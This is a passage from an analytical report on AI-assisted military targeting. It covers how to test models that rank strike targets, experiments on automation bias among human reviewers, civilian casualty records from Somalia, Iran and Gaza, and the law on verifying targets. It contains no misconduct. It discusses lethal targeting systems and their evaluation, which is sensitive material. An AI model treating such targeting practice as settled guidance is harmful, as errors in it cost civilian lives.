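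Researchers could test a language model on old cases. They could take files as they stood on the day before a strike and have the model rank them several times, presenting them in a different order each time. They would then compare the rankings with what each site turned out to be. They would have to use sites the model could not recognise from its training data, because a current model may have read about the most notorious mistakes.

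The number of files needed is a practical obstacle. If 2 percent of entries are wrong, 1,000 files contain only 20 errors. A model that put 16 of those 20 at the bottom of its ranking, or flagged them, would have a measured success rate of 80 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Narrowing that range would take many thousands of files with reliable answers.

Reliable evidence of what each site actually was is scarce. Investigators tend to establish this after a strike that caused an outcry. Usually nobody goes back to confirm that an unremarkable warehouse was a weapons store, and sites low on the list may never be visited or bombed. A test limited to investigated strikes would therefore include too many that caused an outcry, while one that relied on the military's own damage reports would repeat any errors in the original files.

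An exercise such as Scarlet Dragon can avoid this problem because the organisers can plant outdated entries. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the organisers should base them on real cases such as the Minab entry.

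## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

When a model marks a school as a military target, a reviewer can still catch the mistake and prevent the strike. But reviewers can also accept wrong recommendations (automation bias) or reject correct ones because a machine made them (algorithm aversion).

Air defence crews have both relied too heavily on machine output and wrongly rejected it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot system's tracking and identification software contributed to them, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the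 crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone strikes. In the first, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants did not know the robot's responses were random, and they were not told during the session whether their answers were right.

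When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72 percent before any advice and fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer and became more confident, although its agreement was equally meaningless. Participants who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. In the second experiment, which used virtual robots, participants again changed their answer in most cases when the robot disagreed.

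Participants who deferred to the robot may have been acting reasonably. If a person is right 72 percent of the time, an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 32 of 100 cases. The adviser will be right in about 25 of those and the person in about 7, so the person does better by following the adviser. This is true as long as the adviser is right more than 72 percent of the time. The participants overestimated the robot, however, and could not discover this without feedback, which targeting staff often lack too. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they designed the task to make the stakes feel grave, not to reproduce real targeting.

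### Advice that people could check

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, after participants gave an answer, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

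Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes people who corrected real mistakes, so it does not measure automation bias alone. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets from the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, civilians switched to its answer in about 18 percent of rounds and cadets in about 8 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The raw figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent are about half as large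 because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 58 percent in the robot experiment because they include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians), wrong advice overturned about 11 percent of cadets' right answers and 35 percent of civilians'. Both figures are well below 58 percent. One likely reason is that these participants could look at the aircraft again in their guide, while those in the robot experiment could not look again at a symbol that had vanished.

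Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched answers. It therefore appears to count a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer as having rejected correct advice. The totals support this reading. Cadets received AI advice in 516 easy rounds, and the advice could have been correct in only about half of them. The study counts 229 of the 516 as rejections of correct advice, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90 percent of the correct advice they received.

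The difference in how cadets and civilians responded to wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

### Reviewers who distrust or ignore the machine

The largest experiment on military personnel found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting tool. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Neither the paper's abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay *The Effect of Military AI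 on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) gives the size of the difference.

The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. If people approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by officers and 70 percent of those proposed by software, while only half of each deserved approval, they would favor the officers and still approve far too many of the software's proposals.

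The finding also seems to conflict with the Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second approvals. One of Schneier's readers pointed this out and wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

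The experiment and the officers' accounts could also both be accurate. Officers told +972 Magazine that they had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. An analyst following such a policy may approve the software's targets despite distrusting it. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an individual's bias from procedures that instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey of individuals would not detect the effect of such procedures.

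In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed trainee officers in Australia video clips of a person approaching a patrol and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference for 54 participants who saw clear video, or for another 27 who saw darkened, blurred video.

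Participants ignored correct labels as well as wrong ones. Using their model, the researchers estimated that in one set of clear clips, participants decided correctly 94 percent of the time when the person held a rifle and 32 percent when the person held an oddly shaped camera. The estimates were the same whether the label was right or wrong, so an accurate label did not protect the person with the camera. Participants also stayed confident in their wrong decisions. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre on related simulations notes that most researchers assume people give such data at least some weight, and that this assumption may be wrong.

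The samples were too small to rule out moderate effects. For blurred versions of the same clips, the estimated share of correct decisions was 87 percent with wrong labels and 70 percent with no labels, but this 17-point difference could be due to chance.

### What changes reliance

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment relied slightly more on the machine in difficult rounds, switching their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit, seven seconds instead of ten, and a more heavily obscured aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of haste. Both limits are far shorter than the 29 minutes per target in the earlier staffing example. None of these experiments varied workload, and participants made only 10 or 12 decisions each, too few to show how people behave after several hundred.

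People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often after AI advice, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly later switched after 18 percent of AI recommendations, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. A short course on AI could therefore increase misplaced trust, while practice at identifying targets may reduce it.

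The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the extra trust did not help the cadets, although Kahn and colleagues regard it as well calibrated and believing a tested tool is usually sensible. A displayed confidence of 90 percent could similarly mislead an analyst if the software is right far less often, as the US Air Force's missile detector was.

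Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice and, according to the article, promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But a detailed file can be wrong, and reports of activity at the base beside the Minab school could have made the school's false label more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that designs work best when they get users to verify an output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

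Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer should protect their independence, and it leaves a record of their initial judgment. The aircraft and robot experiments both used this order, but neither compared it with showing the recommendation first, so they do not establish how much it helps. Participants in the robot experiment often deferred to the machine even after making their own decision.

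Earlier exposure to a machine can also affect a person's first judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which civilians who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has spent months with the same software may therefore repeat its mistakes when checking a site without it.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

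In most of these experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. A working system should be wrong much less often, which could make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often staff would miss a good system's rare mistakes.

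However, a more accurate system can lead to fewer mistaken strikes even if reviewers over-rely on it and miss a larger share of its errors. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss half of them, 10 errors get through. If 500 are wrong and reviewers miss a tenth, 50 get through.

The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. A cadet who chose the wrong aircraft harmed no one, and cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks for completing the survey. An officer who expects a strike to kill children may check more carefully, while one who fears that a launcher will fire on a city may check less.

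Most sessions were also short. The aircraft survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying a working relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war.

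After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, in almost equal shares for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. Some may have changed only because the researchers asked again, as the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. The question also had no correct answer, so the study is more relevant to judgements of proportionality than to checking what a building is. It suggests that a reviewer's view of acceptable civilian harm may depend on the most recent advice.

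These experiments also leave out an important type of mistake, which is failing to act because the software gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from acting on wrong advice, but their design could test only responses to wrong advice. The officials who said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence were describing a missing warning. A January 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks adds that software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. Someone who reviews a ranked list may not see what the software left off, even after examining every entry.

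### Measuring whether review works

An armed force can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on experiments with other people. The share of recommendations they reject is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret. In the invented examples below, three headquarters each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 28.

| Headquarters | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
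|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 8 | 80 |
| Accurate machine, reviewers who reject at random | 20 | 1 | 27 | 19 |

All three have a rejection rate of 2.8 percent, but the number of wrong recommendations that get through ranges from 2 to 80. A minimum rejection quota would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting entries at random.

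Time per item is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were too short, such as the 20-second ones reported from Gaza. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since an officer can spend an hour rereading an outdated folder. Averages also hide rushed reviews. If 90 entries get one minute each and 10 get an hour, the average is almost seven minutes. A log of how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened any evidence from outside the folder is more informative.

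The most direct test of reviewers is to plant errors among the machine's recommendations and count how many they catch. The organisers would also need entries they know to be correct, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. They could have another group review the same entries without the machine's recommendations, to learn whether the software makes people better or worse at the job. The system would have to keep every planted entry out of any strike plan, whatever the reviewer decided.

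If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80 percent, with a plausible range of 67 to 89 percent. The rate also gives an estimate of the real errors they missed:

> Real errors on the list ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate

If the same reviewers caught 16 real errors, the list probably contained about 20, and the reviewers missed about four. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, these estimates will be too low.

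Organisers should also vary where the evidence of an error lies. Some planted folders could contain a contradiction, while others could be consistent but outdated, so that only new imagery or a public website would reveal the mistake. Reviewers who catch the contradictions but miss the outdated folders are paying attention but need access to newer evidence and time to look at it.

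## What civilian casualty records can show

Supporters of machine-assisted targeting say it spares civilians, because better information should mean fewer mistaken strikes. If so, civilian deaths should fall when a military adopts such a system and nothing else changes. Shabibi (2026) looked for such a fall in Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026.

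The United States had fought a covert campaign in Somalia for over a decade, mainly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Project Maven's vision software reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that relies on this date, compares the two years before that month with the two years after. The first three rows below are from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

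| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. The article names other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to determine AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

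Most of the rise in deaths went with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because it is based on only about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second.

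Developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have been well suited to strikes there. But the comparison involves Maven's first generation, which makes it poor evidence about the current system.

### What else changed in Somalia

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could raise the number of strikes and the deaths from each one, even without new software.

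The increase in strikes also began too early for Maven to have started it. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total, and his first year was mostly over by December 2017. Later totals also varied by president. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, the United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden, when the military was giving Maven to many more users. Maven may still have helped find more targets when the government wanted more strikes.

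Casualty counts also depend on how thoroughly people investigate. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reported that Amnesty International disputed this after investigating five strikes. If such attention led journalists and residents to document more deaths afterward, the later period would show more casualties even if the strikes were no deadlier.

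Airwars builds its Somalia database from official statements, news reports, photos, social media and internal military documents obtained by journalists, according to The Intercept (2020). Such material can leave it unclear whose aircraft dropped a bomb. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 that classed only 14 as "US supported". Airwars lists 64 alleged American strikes for nearly the same period, so the two counts must use different definitions or evidence. Because the baseline is only 25 deaths, assigning one or two deadly strikes to the wrong country could change the comparison considerably.

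Official counts of civilian deaths are usually much lower than independent ones. U.S. Africa Command accepts responsibility for civilian harm only if the available evidence makes it more likely than not that its actions caused the harm. It confirmed strikes near the town of Jamaame but found that reports of 10 to 12 deaths there in November 2025 did not meet this standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. In the war against Islamic State, Airwars tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's actions, while the coalition admitted 1,437 casualties. Many of those admissions began with a referral from Airwars, so the official total partly reflects how much work outsiders did.

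### Fewer deaths per strike, more deaths in total

Total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of deaths per strike. A system can lower the average and still be followed by more deaths, as in this invented example:

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| After the system | 300 | 60 | 0.2 |

If the number of strikes triples and deaths per strike fall by half, total deaths rise by 50 percent. An official citing the drop in deaths per strike and a critic citing the rise in total deaths would both be telling the truth. When strikes triple, total deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by more than two-thirds.

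Whether the system saved lives depends on what would have happened without it. If the air force would have carried out all 300 strikes anyway, they would have killed 120 people at the old rate, so the system saved 60. If 200 of the strikes happened only because software found the targets, the other 100 would have killed 40 people at the old rate, so the system added 20 deaths. A casualty record includes only the 60 deaths that occurred. It also leaves out anyone the extra strikes protected, for instance by destroying launchers aimed at a city.

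The lower average may not come from better targeting either. The same totals can arise when the air force strikes more often in open country:

| | Strikes in open country (0.1 deaths each) | Strikes in towns (0.7 deaths each) | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 5 + 35 = 40 |
| After | 250 | 50 | 25 + 35 = 60 |

A strike in either setting is just as dangerous as before, yet the average has halved. A move into towns would raise the average and could make a useful system look harmful.

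The time of a strike can matter as much as its location. An investigation supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to examine 884 American and coalition air operations. It found that night strikes caused the largest share of civilian casualties, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser, explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night, when his children are there too. Software that locates people well could therefore make strikes on correctly identified targets more dangerous to their families. The investigation also linked the casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

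### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man called Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi's account of the raid, which draws on Manson's book. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that helicopters hit him and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but it never released the results of that review.

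If this account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of detection accuracy would count the Barisha case as a success. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, which required a judgement about who was inside and where they were going.

The case also shows how detecting more objects can endanger civilians. Without the alert, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed. But if fighters had been driving towards the raid, the same alert could have saved the soldiers' lives. One case is not enough to determine which outcome is more common, and the military has not published a list of Maven's other detections.

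### Counting the dead in Iran

Dorsey cites a June 2026 Airwars overview that documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. Airwars works mainly from open sources. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how Airwars researchers spent months combing through these sources after the Minab strike and published the victims' names and ages. Publishing names lets other people find duplicates and errors. Open-source research can miss victims whom nobody mentioned in public, which was a serious problem during Iran's internet blackout.

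Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) also uses a network of people inside the country. It had recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, including 217 children, according to *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) by HRA, CIVIC and Airwars. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* reports that HRA later documented 12,798 separate attacks by both countries up to 8 April. The United States alone reported hitting more than 13,000 targets by then, so HRA's record probably lacks many of the strikes, even allowing for the difference between counting attacks and counting targets.

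Two other counts also include deaths among fighters. Hengaw, a human rights organisation, gives one in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). Tehran Times' *Martyrs* quotes an Iranian official who gives the other.

| Source | All deaths | Civilian deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hengaw | at least 7,650 | 1,030 | 13% |
| Iranian official, in Tehran Times | 3,468 | 1,460 | 42% |

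The two civilian counts differ by 430, but the implied numbers of dead fighters differ by about 4,600. The difference in fighter deaths is the main reason the civilian share of deaths, which someone might use to judge the campaign's precision, could be 13 or 42 percent. Iran's government also has reasons to understate its military losses. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American organisation NIAC, gives a range of 1,030 to 2,362 civilian deaths across sources and reports that about 40 percent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable.

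Airwars' total for Iran comes to about 42 deaths a day. Dorsey mentions a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day during the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq in 2003. In that campaign, a ground army was also fighting its way into Iraqi cities, and nearly a third of the bombs were unguided. The lower figure for Iran may have more to do with those differences than with Maven, so the comparison does not establish that AI has made targeting much safer.

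A single strike can also have a large effect on the total. The strike on the Minab school accounts for about 9 percent of the deaths Airwars documented, even at the lowest estimate of its toll. Correcting that one target entry would have made the campaign's record look noticeably better, even with every other decision unchanged.

Foreign Policy In Focus writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If that is correct, there are almost no strikes without Maven to compare them with. The 40-day count also ends before the fighting did. According to *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026), Iran reported 18 deaths from American strikes on one night in September, four of them at a wedding.

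### Gaza in 2021 and 2023

Israel used AI to produce targets in both its May 2021 operation in Gaza and the war that began in October 2023. The UN counted about 260 Palestinian deaths in the 2021 operation, when the air force struck 1,500 targets. Gaza's Health Ministry counted about 11,000 in the first 35 days of the later war, when the army reported 15,000 targets. Deaths per target rose from roughly 0.17 to 0.73.

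The ratio is rough because both death tolls include fighters, and the later one also includes people who died in ground fighting. Still, a fourfold rise between two campaigns that both used AI suggests that knowing whether an army uses such software does little to predict how many people will die. By the second campaign, the army had loosened its rules on whom to bomb and how many civilians a strike could kill, according to the Israeli officers' accounts.

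Gaza's towns are so dense that a bomb can hit the intended flat and also kill the family next door, which makes comparison with Iran or Somalia harder. Dorsey notes that the bombing damaged or destroyed over 80 percent of Gaza's buildings, even though Israel described many individual strikes as precise.

The journalist Yuval Abraham argues that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of attacks that appeared to be based on data. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes him and adds that AI was not the only cause of the faster killing. Casualty records can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how Israel would have fought without the software.

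### Tools that could protect civilians

The case that targeting software protects civilians rests more on plausible uses than on casualty figures. Software could show planners that a school stands beside a target, warn them that a crowd has gathered, or help them choose an hour when a building is empty. If a warning stops a strike, there are no casualties to record, so the software's successes are much harder to find than its failures. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm with AI and blames a deeply flawed target selection process. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no casualty data.

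The most specific official claim is in the Pentagon's annual report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands prevent civilian harm. According to Dorsey's account of the report, the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an army exercise, these reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent.

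At that rate, a check that used to take four hours would take about seven minutes. As with Maven's other time savings, the benefit to civilians depends on whether commanders use the time for more checks or more strikes.

Dorsey objects that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. A tool could quickly validate an outdated map. The exercise would be more informative if the Pentagon also published how many schools and clinics the staff missed with and without the tool. Results from other places would also be needed, because good civilian maps of one country don't guarantee good maps of another.

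The same report records that the centre's staff fell from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. For one narrow task, nine people with a tool that is 33 times faster could do more than 40 people without it. But people still have to decide what a warning means, argue for a different weapon or a delay, and investigate afterwards. If civilian harm rose after 2025, the new tools and the staff cuts would both be possible causes.

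### Records that would settle the question

The military may not have recorded whether AI contributed to a given strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It was part of a wave of attacks on more than 85 targets, which Central Command's technology chief said Maven had helped to identify. The military later accepted that the strike had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology chief had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

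For each strike, a useful record would show whether the software found the target, ranked it, recommended the weapon or only displayed a map. It would also give the type of target, the surroundings, the time of day, the rules of engagement in force, the predicted civilian harm and what investigators later found. The record should also include rejected targets and the reason for each rejection, because they are the only direct evidence of strikes that a warning prevented. Some of this should already be practical. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could copy that label into the strike record.

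With such records, researchers could compare similar strikes under the same rules. A headquarters could run a stronger test by choosing target files at random for an extra AI check, while still putting every file through the full normal review. If more wrong entries are found in the files that get the extra check than in the others, the difference is very likely due to the tool, and researchers can learn this without waiting for a strike.

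Measuring a tool's effect on civilian casualties takes far more cases. If civilians were harmed in 1 in 7 strikes without the tool and 1 in 10 with it, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The Somalia comparison has only 217 strikes. The Iran campaign was large enough, but Maven reportedly supported nearly every American strike there, so researchers would have to compare strikes by what Maven did in each. Congress could require the Pentagon to keep these records and give independent researchers access to them. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

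## Who is legally responsible for a machine-ranked strike

Better records could show how a target was chosen, but not who is legally responsible for the strike. States and individuals face different legal tests, so a government can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody committed a crime.

Suppose a database still lists a clinic as a barracks ten years after the soldiers left. A language model ranks the entry fourth of 300 targets, an officer approves it in 50 seconds, and a missile kills 30 patients and staff. The state, the officer, the superiors who set the pace, the analysts who maintained the database and the companies that supplied the software could all bear some responsibility. Each one's responsibility depends largely on the duty to verify targets.

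### What the duty to verify requires

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC edition) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify a target, which includes checking whether it has special protection, as medical buildings do. The duty therefore covers the staff who put the clinic on the list as well as the officer who approved it.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that a commander who attacks from a distance may rely on intelligence services but must assess how reliable their information is. It also cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign from the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to that report, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and ensure that staff use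 the technical means they have. An inquiry into the clinic would therefore examine how commanders gathered and assessed intelligence, as well as the officer's 50 seconds.

If there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building is being used to support military action, Article 52 also requires attackers to presume that it is not. An outdated label can keep this rule from applying, because an officer who reads "barracks" may have no doubt about the building's use.

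Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A list ranked by threat alone does not reveal such choices. If the fifth entry is worth about as much as the fourth but stands in open country, it should rank above the fourth, unless the air force is going to strike both anyway.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that when software processes the intelligence, commanders must also verify that the software is reliable. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that planners would breach this duty if they could choose which data a platform uses and have it flag old records, but failed to do so. Bo assumed that the platform already had such functions, but Bloomberg's later reporting suggests that Maven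 gained at least some of them after the strike. An officer on shift cannot validate a language model, so the duty to verify the software's reliability makes most sense for the command that adopts the model.

The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out its version of that duty. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition added a section on verifying targets. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* reports that an earlier edition warned such a presumption could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians.

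The American standard is still looser than the treaty's wording. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) describes it as a duty of diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible. The Manual also does not treat mistakes or accidents as violations by themselves. In the clinic case, the word "barracks" is information indicating a military objective, so the officer may have satisfied the presumption. Whether anyone took feasible steps to check that word is a separate question.

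### Two readings of speed

When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that "everything feasible" depends on the circumstances and on the information and means available at the time (WIPO, a UN agency, reproduces the text). Both sides of the debate over haste could cite this wording.

One view is that time pressure is a circumstance that limits which precautions are feasible. The Law of War Manual leans toward this view when it affirms that commanders may act at the "speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of what they know. The view applies most clearly to a launcher that is about to fire.

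The opposing view is that an attacker who chose the schedule cannot use it as an excuse. Boothby (2026), a retired senior lawyer of the Royal Air Force, points out in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the first day of the war followed a long military build-up, which gave planners every opportunity to choose targets with care. On this view, better tools also raise the standard, because they are among the "means available". If the software can retrieve last month's satellite image in ten seconds, looking at that image is feasible even for an officer with one minute.

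The treaty text does not settle whether time pressure counts if the attacker created it. But the duty binds both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it, so an investigator can judge each by the time they had. The officer had 50 seconds to decide on the clinic, while the planners may have had months.

Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if fast, machine-assisted approval becomes normal, lawyers may start to judge "reasonable" conduct by that practice, and once-routine checks may seem exceptional.

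### The state

Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 binds the United States to the same rule. The rule applies whether a model, a formula or a clerk ranked the clinic fourth. Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that even autonomous weapons raise no unique problem here, because a commander still authorises their use.

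Proving that the strike broke the law is harder. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the rule of distinction. Boothby says the Minab strike appears to have violated it, because the school was a civilian object. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that it did if the attackers believed in good faith that the building belonged to the base. Just Security notes that the United States accepts a reasonable good-faith belief as compliance.

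Failing to verify a target is a violation in its own right, so the dispute matters less than it seems to. Rona considers that violation almost certain at Minab. In Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026), the group's Washington director says the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". To prove the same violation for the clinic, a claimant would have to show that a practicable check existed and that nobody made it. The software could help the claimant, because a recent image stored in it would be evidence that the staff could have looked at it.

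Article 58 also requires the defending state to keep civilians away from military objectives to the maximum extent feasible. Boothby calls the school's location a clear breach by Iran. Under the protocol, however, the attacker must still take precautions even if the defender illegally uses civilians as shields.

A state that violates the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The United States has more often made *ex gratia* payments without admitting wrongdoing. Kumar notes that these payments are not meant to provide full reparation.

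### The officer who approved the strike

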